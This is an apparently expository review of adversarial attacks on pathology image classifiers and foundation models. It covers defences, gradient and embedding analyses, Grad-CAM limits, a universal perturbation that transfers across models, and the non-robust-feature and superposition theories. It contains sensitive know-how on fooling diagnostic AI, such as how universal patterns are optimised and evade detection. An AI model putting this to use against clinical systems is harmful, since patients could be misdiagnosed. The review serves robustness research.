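The defence lowers accuracy on clean images more when it has to withstand stronger noise. In *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*, Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2025) used microscope images of brain tumours from 303 patients and allowed changes of 8 intensity levels, about 20 times the strongest main attack in the kidney study. During training, they computed noise that pushed each tile's embedding away from those of other tiles from the same slide and patient. Tile accuracy under attack rose from 5.5% to 57%, but accuracy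 on clean tiles fell from 83% to 66%. A simpler version, which used only altered copies of the same tile, scored 44.8% on clean tiles and 44.2% under attack, a small drop due mostly to its already low accuracy on clean tiles.

Adversarial training may also make the perturbations themselves easier to read as changes in tissue, a possibility that neither group examined.

### Smaller gradients and the case for the transformer

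Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found consistently smaller gradients in the transformer than in the ResNet. This bears directly on robustness. Let f be the margin, meaning the logit of the correct subtype minus the logit of its strongest rival. If an attacker can change every pixel value by up to ε, a small attack can lower the margin by about

ε · Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ|,

and the prediction flips once this exceeds f(x). A smaller gradient therefore does limit the prediction shift, but it comes close to restating the robustness that it is supposed to explain. The margin matters just as much. Halving all the logits would halve the gradient of f without protecting a single tile, because the margin would halve too.

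Small gradients can also make a network look robust by giving gradient-based attacks too little signal to find an effective perturbation. The Square attack is a useful check here because it doesn't use gradients. At ε = 0.0015, it changed the ResNet's predictions on 24% of tiles and the transformer's on 3%, so the transformer's resistance was probably real.

The noise also lined up with the borders between patches on the transformer, but had no such pattern on the ResNet. The group concludes that working in patches gives the transformer less information about lines and edges, which makes it less sensitive to fine noise. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) gives a similar explanation for ordinary photographs. The kidney study, though, infers this from how the noise looks. A grid pattern shows that the network processes patches, which was already known, and nobody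 varied the patches to see whether robustness changed. The AdvDrop results also fit the explanation poorly. AdvDrop removes fine detail, which should do little harm if the transformer makes little use of it, yet the attack changed the transformer's predictions on between 45% and 62% of tiles.

The two networks may also have differed in robustness because their developers trained them differently. The group partly tested this with BiT, a convolutional network with more parameters and more pretraining than the ResNet. BiT was no more robust overall, which suggests that the amount of pretraining was not the reason, but this comparison does not control for other details of training. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) did control for them, on photographs, and found no adversarial advantage for transformers once convolutional networks used the same training recipe. The kidney study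 therefore shows that this particular transformer was harder to attack than this particular ResNet, but not whether the architecture was the cause. Later work, including *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, attacked foundation models that are themselves transformers.

### What two principal components leave out

The group also plotted the embeddings of the 150 highest-scoring tiles before and after the attack. Each embedding had 2,048 numbers in the ResNet and 768 in the transformer. The group reduced these to two by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and rescaled each to run from 0 to 1. The transformer's subtypes formed clearer clusters than the ResNet's, and the attack disturbed them less. Distance measurements also showed that the transformer's tiles lay closer to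 the centre of their own class and that its class centres lay further apart.

High-scoring tiles are a favourable sample, since the network is already confident about them. A more basic problem is that the plot's axes have no necessary connection to the prediction. The last layer computes the margin from an embedding z as

f = w·z + b,

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. When an attack moves the embedding by Δ, the margin changes by w·Δ. The plot shows only how far Δ reaches along the two directions of greatest variation, and w plays no part in choosing them.

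In a made-up embedding of three numbers, (a, b, c), a and b vary widely between tiles and c varies little, so the plot shows a and b. If the margin is 0.1a + 3c, a tile at (10, 0, 1) has a margin of 4. An attack that moves c from 1 to −1 lowers the margin to −2 and flips the prediction, but the tile's dot in the plot doesn't move. A different attack could move b from 0 to 20, which would send the dot far across the plot without changing the margin.

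*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both perfectly on new inputs. The easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in the layer before the output and the hard one for about 5%, so the first principal components showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no sign of the hard one. In a tissue classifier, an attack on a low-variance feature could likewise go unnoticed in the plot, even if the prediction depended heavily on that feature.

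UMAP plots, which Foote and colleagues used for the breast tiles, can also be hard to interpret. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) describes an informal test in which people looked at plots of four networks' embeddings and tried to identify the network with about 70% accuracy. The other three exceeded 90%. People chose correctly about half the time, which is better than the one in four expected from guessing but poor for a method that the paper found 45 articles using to check what a network had learned.

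Measuring distances in the full embedding would avoid the projection, but raw distances depend on scale. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the last layer's weights by ten would put the clusters ten times further apart without changing any prediction, with or without an attack. Robustness depends on how far a tile's embedding lies from the decision boundary compared with how far the attack can move it. Widely spaced clusters give little protection if the encoder turns a tiny pixel change into a large change in the embedding.

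Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues say only that robustness "is associated with" better separation between the classes, although they present this under the heading of mechanism. Their wording is right because the association rests on two networks, and any other difference between them would correlate with robustness just as well. The tidier plots after the attack are also partly a consequence of robustness because, as with the breast tiles, a prediction can hardly flip unless the embedding moves.

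Testing whether well-separated clusters cause robustness requires training a network to have them. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) did this as a defence, adding a training penalty that forces the classes apart. On small photographs, the defended network reportedly kept 32% accuracy under attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* retested it with AutoAttack and found 0.28% accuracy under attack and 89% on clean images. A network can therefore be trained for well-separated classes and still have almost no robustness, though one failed defence doesn't show that separation never helps.

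### Heat maps that stayed the same

On unaltered tiles, Grad-CAM maps usually highlighted one region for the ResNet and several for the transformer. As the attack grew stronger, the ResNet's highlighted area spread over larger and possibly irrelevant parts of the tile. The transformer's maps did not visibly change, which is puzzling because its kidney AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.827. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues interpret the unchanged maps as a stable focus on relevant regions, which they think partly explains the transformer's robustness.

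An unchanged heat map can't explain a changed prediction, but most of the transformer's predictions didn't change. At the strongest main setting, the attack flipped 65 of its 450 tiles, about 14%. A typical attacked tile kept its label, so there was no particular reason for its map to change. AUROC can fall further than this suggests because it also reflects scores that drop without crossing the decision boundary. Maps from a mixture of flipped and unflipped tiles therefore mostly describe tiles on which the attack failed.

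Even on a tile whose prediction flipped, the heat map might have stayed the same. Grad-CAM normally explains the logit of a single class, and *DiffGradCAM* (2025) criticises this because a prediction depends on how the logits compare. Say a tile has a clear cell logit of 5 and a papillary logit of 3, and an attack changes them to 4.9 and 6. The prediction flips to papillary, but the clear cell logit barely changes, so the clear cell map may look much as it did before. If we switch to the papillary map after the flip, the two maps will differ partly because they explain different classes. Mapping the difference between the two logits, for both the original and attacked tiles, would avoid both problems.

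A convolutional network's prediction can also change while its heat map stays nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues perturbed chest X-rays to reverse a network's findings while preserving its saliency maps. The average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.01, but the maps, including those from Grad-CAM, stayed similar to the originals. In one example, the predicted probability of a collapsed area of lung dropped from 67% to 2%. Ordinary projected gradient descent is not designed to preserve the maps, so these results show what is possible, but not what happened to the kidney tiles.

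Zhang and colleagues also propose measuring the correlation, across many images, between how much the prediction changes and how much the map changes, which would suit the kidney data. No method they tested on the X-rays scored above 0.25. Measuring the maps would also be better than judging them by eye. In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) measured maps from five convolutional networks with an index of structural similarity. They found a consistent shift in all five under attack, which agrees with the ResNet result.

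The proper test for the transformer is to compare how much the attack changed the maps of the 65 flipped tiles with how much it changed the maps of tiles that received equally strong noise but kept their label. If the maps changed equally little in both groups, Grad-CAM is missing whatever changed the prediction. The ResNet is even better suited to this comparison, because the attack flipped the predictions for 226 of its 450 tiles and left the other 224 unchanged. If the highlighted area spread just as much in both groups, the spreading is an effect of the noise and does little to explain why a prediction flipped.

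## One noise pattern that disrupts many pathology foundation models

Most of the noise in the breast and kidney studies was specific to one tile and one network. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced the term "universal" for a fixed pattern that changes a classifier's answer on most images, and Foote and colleagues found one for their breast network. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) described a pattern that also disrupts foundation models not used to compute it. A longer version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (June 2026), includes more datasets and more kinds of model.

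The pattern appears to do more than change the predicted class. If the group is right, it makes a model's embeddings stop representing tissue, so asking which tissue feature changed gives a misleading answer.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar models and datasets

The group computed the pattern on the foundation model UNI2-h, using 900 tiles of bowel tissue and no labels. They optimized it to push each tile's embedding as far as possible from its original direction. Using 100,000 tiles instead did not make the pattern stronger.

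To measure the disruption, the group trained a simple classifier on each foundation model's embeddings of clean tiles, using nine classes such as fat, smooth muscle and tumour. They then added the same pattern to all 7,180 tiles in a test set from 50 other patients.

| Foundation model | Accuracy on clean tiles | Accuracy with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (used to compute the pattern) | 97.37% | 12.27% |
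| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% |

Accuracy also fell on four other foundation models. All seven are transformers, the type of network that had resisted attack better in the kidney study. Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the pattern's structure rather than its strength.

The same pattern also lowered accuracy on other tissue. On tumour tiles of six cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), accuracy fell by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The preprint had reported a drop of about 20% for all of them. On LC25000, a collection of lung and colon tiles, the group tested two convolutional networks. KimiaNet classified 92.75% of clean tiles correctly but only 46.89% with the pattern added, and CSCO's accuracy dropped from 83.14% to 20.01%. LC25000 has five classes of equal size, so CSCO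 did no better than random guessing.

The effect on whole slides is less clear. The group computed a similar pattern for the image encoder of SlideChat, a system that answers questions about slides. SlideChat's accuracy on oestrogen-receptor status fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, but its average accuracy across all tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. The group concludes that pooling does not smooth out the damage. The receptor result supports this conclusion much better than the average does.

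Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology* that damage can survive pooling. They perturbed one random tile per slide, again by pushing its embedding away from the original. In the worst case for tumour detection, the accuracy of the slide-level model TITAN fell from 98.32% to 41.78%, a far larger drop than the "up to 20%" in their abstract.

### Directed shifts and collapse

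In a directed shift, an attack moves a tile's embedding into the region of another class, so that the model misclassifies tumour as normal colon, for example. In a collapse, the embeddings of different tissues become alike, and the model can no longer identify what any of the tiles contain.

Wang and colleagues also used the classifier and the correct labels to make noise for individual UNI2-h tiles. This noise reduced accuracy on those tiles to 0.00% but left accuracy on new tiles at 95.00%. Guessing among nine classes would give about 11%, so the 0.00%, like the AUROC of zero in the kidney study, suggests that the noise pushed predictions toward wrong classes rather than removing information. Accuracy under the universal pattern was 12.27%, close to guessing, as we would expect if the pattern removed the tissue information.

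The group offers three more pieces of evidence for collapse. In UMAP and principal-component plots, the separate tissue clusters merge. Maps comparing the embedding of the whole tile with the model's representation of each small patch show high similarity over tissue structures before the attack and scattered similarity afterwards. The classifier's probabilities spread over the wrong classes instead of peaking at one.

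The probabilities are probably the best of the three pieces of evidence, since a directed shift would normally produce a peak. The plots have the weaknesses described for the kidney study, and a scattered map is hard to interpret without a map for random noise of the same strength to compare it with. The probabilities also spread differently in other foundation models, so collapse in UNI2-h doesn't show that they all collapse.

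These results don't quite show that the tissue information is gone, because the attack only has to make an embedding point away from its original direction. If it turned every embedding z into −z, the attack would succeed perfectly and the old classifier would fail, but the classes would be as far apart as before. A new classifier trained on the attacked tiles could easily separate them. Training one would therefore be a good test. If it also scored near 12%, that would show the classes had merged, at least to the point where a simple classifier can't separate them. One fixed pattern seems unlikely to reverse every embedding so neatly, and collapse is the more natural reading, but the reported accuracies are compatible with both.

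Work on ordinary photographs gives some reason to expect a collapse. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared a network's logits for an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two. When the perturbation was a universal pattern aimed at one class, the logits for the sum resembled those for the pattern and had almost no correlation with those for the image. They conclude that the image acts as noise on top of the pattern. When the perturbation was made for a single image, the image's own logits were still recognisable in those for the sum, and the perturbation disrupted the prediction only in combination with that image.

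The effect was weaker for universal patterns with no target class, which are more similar to the pathology pattern. The same test would be easy to run on UNI2-h by embedding the pattern on a plain grey image and measuring how close the attacked tiles' embeddings are to that embedding.

### Asking which feature changed

The table shows what a directed attack and a collapse might do to two tiles in an invented embedding whose three features represent tumour cells, lymphocytes and mucin.

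| Tile | Original | After a directed attack | After a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | (5, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Lymphocytes | (0, 5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

After the directed attack on the tumour tile, it is correct and useful to say that the tumour feature fell. The shift is still spurious, but we know which part of the model's representation the noise affected.

After the collapse, the tumour tile has changed by (−4, 0, +1) and the lymphocyte tile by (+1, −4, 0). A tool that lists the largest changes would report a loss of tumour cells in the first and a loss of lymphocytes in the second. A pathologist would find both explanations plausible, even though the same noise pattern had the same effect on both tiles. If every attacked embedding ends near one point c, a tile's embedding z changes by about c − z, which depends mostly on what the tile originally contained.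 The list of features therefore describes the original tile and gives very little information about the attack.

To recognise a collapse, an experimenter has to compare many tiles. The embeddings of attacked tiles from different classes lie much closer together than those of the originals, and they may lie far from those of every real tile. Another sign is that unrelated predictions fail at the same time. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) found that attacking the embedding of a general image model disrupted several tasks at once, while an attack aimed at one task carried over poorly to others. In pathology, simultaneous failures are only a hint of collapse, because actually replacing a tumour with normal tissue would also change several predictions.

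The position of the noise is also a poor guide to why a prediction changed. On lymph node slides, Liu and colleagues found that perturbing a normal tile in a slide containing tumour could make the model classify the whole slide as normal, even though that tile contained no tumour evidence to remove.

### Smooth muscle and false nuclei

Across the models tested, the pattern did less damage to smooth muscle than to other tissue. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* attributes this to muscle's dense, even texture, which it says fine noise cannot fully disrupt. But empty background, one of the nine classes, is more uniform than muscle, and fat tiles are mostly empty space, so by this reasoning both should resist the noise at least as well as muscle, yet the paper singles out only muscle.

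Muscle tiles might also appear to resist because the classifier tends to predict "muscle" for damaged embeddings, in which case those tiles would keep their correct label by luck. The spread-out probabilities are evidence against a strong bias of this kind, but even a slight one could raise muscle's score. Counting how many attacked tiles from the other eight classes are labeled "muscle" would test for this bias. If there is none, the group's explanation still needs a test, such as checking whether smoother tiles within each class have embeddings that move less.

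When magnified, the pattern shows dark spots that look like scattered nuclei, along with a grid that matches the transformer's patches, as in the kidney study. The group suggests that all pathology models rely heavily on nuclei, so false ones disrupt them all. False nuclei could explain the damage to KimiaNet and CSCO, but the grid can't, because those two models do not divide tiles into patches.

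Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, show how to check such an idea. They cut universal patterns for photographs into small pieces and tested each piece alone. The most effective pieces were also the easiest for people to recognise as the target class. The group's account of the pathology pattern currently rests on how the pattern looks. It would be much more convincing if the nucleus-like pieces, tested alone, caused most of the disruption.

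### Whether the pattern is invisible

The abstract calls the changes "visually imperceptible", but the pattern can change each pixel value by up to 20 out of 255, 40 times the limit of 0.5 that was enough in the breast study. Liu and colleagues describe a limit of 4 as generally imperceptible. Pulfer and colleagues used a limit of 8 and kept the root mean square change to about 2.5. Changes spread evenly between −20 and 20 would have a root mean square of about 11.5.

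Some evidence suggests that the pattern is hard to see. The doctor in the kidney study reached the detection threshold only at about 33 to 48 levels, a rough estimate for a different kind of noise. The side-by-side pictures of fat, lymphocytes and normal colon also look nearly identical, according to the group. But the paper itself reports "clear visual perturbations" on the TCGA tumour tiles. The abstract's claim is therefore too strong, and the pattern's visibility probably depends on the tissue and how the laboratory prepared the image.

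A visible pattern can still cause a spurious shift, but the false nuclei are a concern because a reader might mistake some of them for real cells. That reader would then no longer be judging the same evidence. A blinded reading like the one in the breast study, with normal tiles included, would show whether readers make this mistake.

A small network trained by the group detected the pattern in 99.66% of attacked tiles and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones. Blurring the tiles restored much of the lost accuracy. An experimenter who sees an unexplained shift could therefore blur both images slightly. If the difference between their scores disappears, that suggests fine noise caused it, although blurring can also remove real detail in the nuclei. A shift that remains after blurring is less conclusive, because the group then computed a new pattern that still worked on blurred tiles.

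### Agreement between models

Several models can react to the same change without having recognised anything real in the tissue, as the universal pattern shows. With the pattern added, UNI2-h was wrong on 87.73% of the test tiles and Virchow2 on 74.48%. These percentages add up to 162.21%, so both models must have been wrong on the same tiles at least 62% of the time. On clean tiles, both were wrong on at most 2.63%.

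The preprint suggested that the pattern transfers because separately trained models have converged on a similar way of representing tissue, an idea found in some general theories of transfer. If so, the pattern should do the most damage to the models most like UNI2-h, but it damaged Virchow2 far more than Prov-GigaPath, which appears to be more like UNI2-h. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Mishra and Lotter, 2025) measured whether tiles that lie far apart in one model's embeddings also lie far apart in another's. UNI2 was most similar to Prov-GigaPath (correlation 0.555), and UNI2 was the pathology model least similar to Virchow2.

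This comparison covers only three models, and the measure describes clean tiles, so it does little to refute the idea of a shared weakness. But it does suggest that assuming models with dissimilar embeddings will fail independently is risky. Mishra and Lotter recommend combining dissimilar models to improve performance, which may be good advice for ordinary slides, but Virchow2 would have been a poor safeguard for UNI2-h here. Prov-GigaPath was relatively resistant, but its accuracy under attack fell from 48.7% to 9.96% when the group added a defence that feeds extra trained inputs to the model.

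Follow-up work from 2026 examined many of the same models under other changes. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models with distortions chosen to do the most harm. Noise, brightness changes and image compression were the most harmful, with AUROCs averaging roughly 0.4 to 0.6 across a range of strengths. The averages for blurring, rotation, cropping and zooming were about 0.8 to 1.0. UNI2 and Virchow2 were among the most robust models, but the universal pattern disrupted both more than it did Prov-GigaPath, so a model's robustness ranking depends a good deal on the attack. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrained ten models, including five of the seven that the group attacked, to make them less sensitive to differences between hospitals, which is a separate problem from adversarial noise.

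Agreement on the new answer is somewhat better evidence than agreement that the answer changed, since disrupted models could give different wrong answers. But models can also make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one benchmark, where chance would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often. Pathology models may behave differently, but shared mistakes would matter for any experiment on edited tissue images. If removing lymphocytes from a tile lowers the instability score in three models, the experimenter can rule out a quirk of one model, but all three may have reacted to a trace left by the editing tool.

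## Why invisible changes can move a prediction

The attacks on breast, kidney and bowel tiles all worked by changing many pixels slightly. Part of the reason such small changes can move a prediction is arithmetic that applies to almost any model with many inputs, but this doesn't explain why training makes a network sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to a pathologist. There are two main theories for this sensitivity, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from artificial data and everyday photographs rather than tissue.

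### Many tiny changes that add up

Take again a model whose tumour logit is a weighted sum of a tile's 150,528 pixel values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. An attacker may change each value by 0.5/255, half of one intensity level, which was enough in the breast study. Moving one value against the sign of its weight lowers the logit by only about 0.00004, but all the changes together lower it by

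150,528 × 0.02 × 0.5/255 ≈ 5.9.

A tile with a logit of 3, or a 95% probability of tumour, falls to −2.9, or about 5%.

If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change at random, about half of the changes raise the logit and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical remainder grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.02 × 0.5/255 ≈ 0.015.

The deliberate attack is about 388 times as effective, although every pixel changes by the same amount in both cases. This is probably also why random noise did almost nothing to the foundation models that the universal pattern disrupted.

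Such a model can still cope with ordinary differences between tiles, because those rarely line up with the weights. If every value varied independently by 0.2, about a hundred times the attacker's limit, the logit would typically vary by only 1.6. (Neighbouring pixels in real tissue vary together, so the true figure would differ.)

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, credit this linear account to Goodfellow and colleagues (2015). They accept that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but argue that it doesn't determine which directions are sensitive. A deep network often behaves roughly like a weighted sum when its input changes very little. The weights were given in the example, but a real network learns them in training, so a theory has to explain what the network gains from depending on patterns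 that nobody can see.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

The breast classifier apparently relied on patterns that are predictive but easily disrupted, and using them may have made it more accurate. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images do contain such patterns, which they call non-robust features.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Let y be +1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average of y·f(x + δ) stays above zero when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image x. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

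This invented tissue example illustrates a case they analyse mathematically. Nucleus size averages +1 in tumour tiles and −1 in normal ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The texture separates the classes better, because its averages lie two standard deviations from the midpoint instead of one. If both measurements have bell-shaped distributions and vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each by its tumour average divided by its variance. Size therefore gets a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 40.

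A typical tumour tile scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the texture by 0.2 changes the score to 1 − 4 = −3, and the classifier classifies the tile as normal even though its nuclei are the same size. Using size alone would avoid this, but accuracy on unaltered tiles would fall from about 99% to 84%. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it produces a classifier that relies on the texture.

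To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues attacked photographs until a network assigned each one to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled them with that class. A picture that people saw as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
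|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, each class relabelled as one fixed other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, so guessing would score about 10%. The 43.7% in the last row is the most surprising result. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new network scored far higher, so it learned much of the correct classification from the perturbations.

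Nobody seems to have published this experiment on tissue, although it would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could attack breast tiles so that the classifier misclassifies tumour as normal and normal as tumour, swap the labels to match, and train a new network on the altered tiles. If the new network classified more than half of a balanced set of unaltered tiles correctly, the perturbations would have carried real information about tumour.

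### Perturbations that carry no useful pattern

The attacked photographs may also have contained faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 points of the random version's 88% accuracy to such traces. This objection is weaker for the fixed version, where the strong visible features all point to the wrong class.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) posed a more direct challenge by building perturbations that fool one network but contain almost nothing another network can learn from. At each step, he changed the image to push the target network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the correct class. The attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent.

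He then repeated the relabelling experiment, shifting each label to the next class on the list. Networks trained on ordinary attacked images scored 23.7% on the correct labels, and those trained on his images scored 2.5%. The networks trained on his images predicted the shifted labels 75.9% of the time, so they had learned from the visible content of the pictures rather than the perturbations.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no faint predictive pattern. He generated plain black and plain white images with slight pixel noise and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can separate these images even if an attacker changes every pixel value by 0.9. He trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 then altered its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training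 after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

Wrong labels can also arise in pathology when a kidney tile inherits its slide's label but shows only fat or stroma. Memorising such labels could make a tile classifier fragile in the same way, though Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues didn't test this.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature, and that networks in their fixed version rely more on the perturbations than on visible content. Nakkiran's repeat supports the second point only in part. With an L2 limit, accuracy was 33.2% on the correct labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones, but with an L∞ limit it was 23.7% and 40.4%. It is reasonable to conclude that ordinary attacks on photographs often exploit useful patterns, and that an attacker can also find perturbations that don't.

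How well this applies to foundation models is less certain, because developers usually train them without diagnostic labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built photographs containing only the non-robust features of a network trained with labels, then trained new networks on them in different ways. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy it would have had with normal photographs. A diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from images, reached 14.1%. With photographs containing only robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%.

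Li and colleagues describe non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one way of training. They tested features from a network trained with labels, so a foundation model could still have non-robust features of its own. The universal pattern shows that such a model can be fragile.

### More features than dimensions

The other main theory concerns how a network stores features, whether or not people can see them. An embedding of n numbers can hold at most n features whose directions are all at right angles to each other. A network can represent more features by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent from most images. But the overlap also causes interference, where reading one feature picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

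Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. The value the network reads for feature j is

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum is the interference. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with the tumour direction by 0.1. An ordinary tile might contain two of them at full strength, which adds 0.2 to the tumour reading, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.5. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of 0.4 adds 50 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2. The arithmetic is the same as for the pixels, with many small contributions all pointing the same way.

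Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea with small artificial networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. They controlled superposition by changing how rare the features were, since the networks stored more features when the features were rarer. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped where networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition.

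Gorton and Lewis have only indirect evidence from real image networks, because no one can yet set the amount of superposition in them. They trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet photographs. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of ordinary networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers of an ordinary network, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

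The increase to 351 fits an attack that works through many overlapping features, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs may need many features to approximate any unusual activity. Testing unusual but harmless images that disturb the network's activity as much as the attack does would help to separate these two explanations.

Stevinson and colleagues made more precise predictions. Their artificial images contained evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence in total. The network had to compress this evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes. If W is the matrix that does the compressing, and w_s and w_t are the directions for the source and target classes, the most effective small perturbation is proportional to

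Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

Projected gradient descent found nearly this perturbation, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), likewise says that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the cause.

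The control experiment is more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Any perturbation that changed the prediction also changed which class had the most evidence, which corresponds to a meaningful change in the tissue.

The group also trained vision transformers on small photographs and narrowed the layer before the final scores. An attack that changed a prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the overlaps between class directions. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrowed layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong regularisation, which makes a network use fewer of its available dimensions, raised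 the correlation even without a narrow layer.

Pathology classifiers are usually more like the case with 0.16. The kidney ResNet had 2,048 numbers in its embedding and only three subtypes to separate, so the subtype directions did not have to overlap. If superposition makes such a classifier fragile, the features that overlap are probably the many tissue features inside the encoder, where overlap is much harder to measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how much superposition matters in ordinary deep networks.

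### Adversarial training and the number of features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should generally reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it can do the opposite. They measured each sparse-autoencoder feature's share p of the total activity and calculated the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

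Ten equally active features give F = 10, and one that dominates the rest brings F close to 1.

On images of handwritten digits and clothing, adversarial training raised F by up to a factor of two when the network separated two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% when there were ten. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. Gorton and Lewis, however, had inferred less superposition in robust versions of the same architecture. The two studies used different photographs and different measures, and both measures depend on how well the autoencoder works.

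Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one short of capacity drops features. A large network that only separates tumour from normal tissue seems to have spare capacity, so adversarial training might well increase its feature count. An increase would not completely refute the superposition account, because interference depends on how the feature directions overlap as well as how many there are. A feature count is therefore a poor measure of a pathology model's robustness.

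Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two theories. He built artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and called the weak ones non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity he tested, which left fewer features to overlap. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the strong features were 30 times the size of the weak ones and the attack was 10% of the average input size. Given how the data were generated, the attack was about six times the largest value a weak feature could take. Real non-robust features in tissue may be harder to separate from the rest.

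### Why one perturbation fools several models

Both theories offer an explanation of transfer. Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features because those features are in the data. They trained five kinds of network on photographs that they had perturbed using a ResNet-50 and relabelled. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds of network that learned most from these photographs. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they didn't transfer and a new network learned nothing useful from them.

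According to Stevinson and colleagues, attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features in similar ways, and correlations in the training data determine how similar the arrangements are. They trained artificial networks from different random starting points. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the evidence for different classes varied independently, 33% when the evidence came in correlated pairs, and 98% when correlations linked all the classes in a ring.

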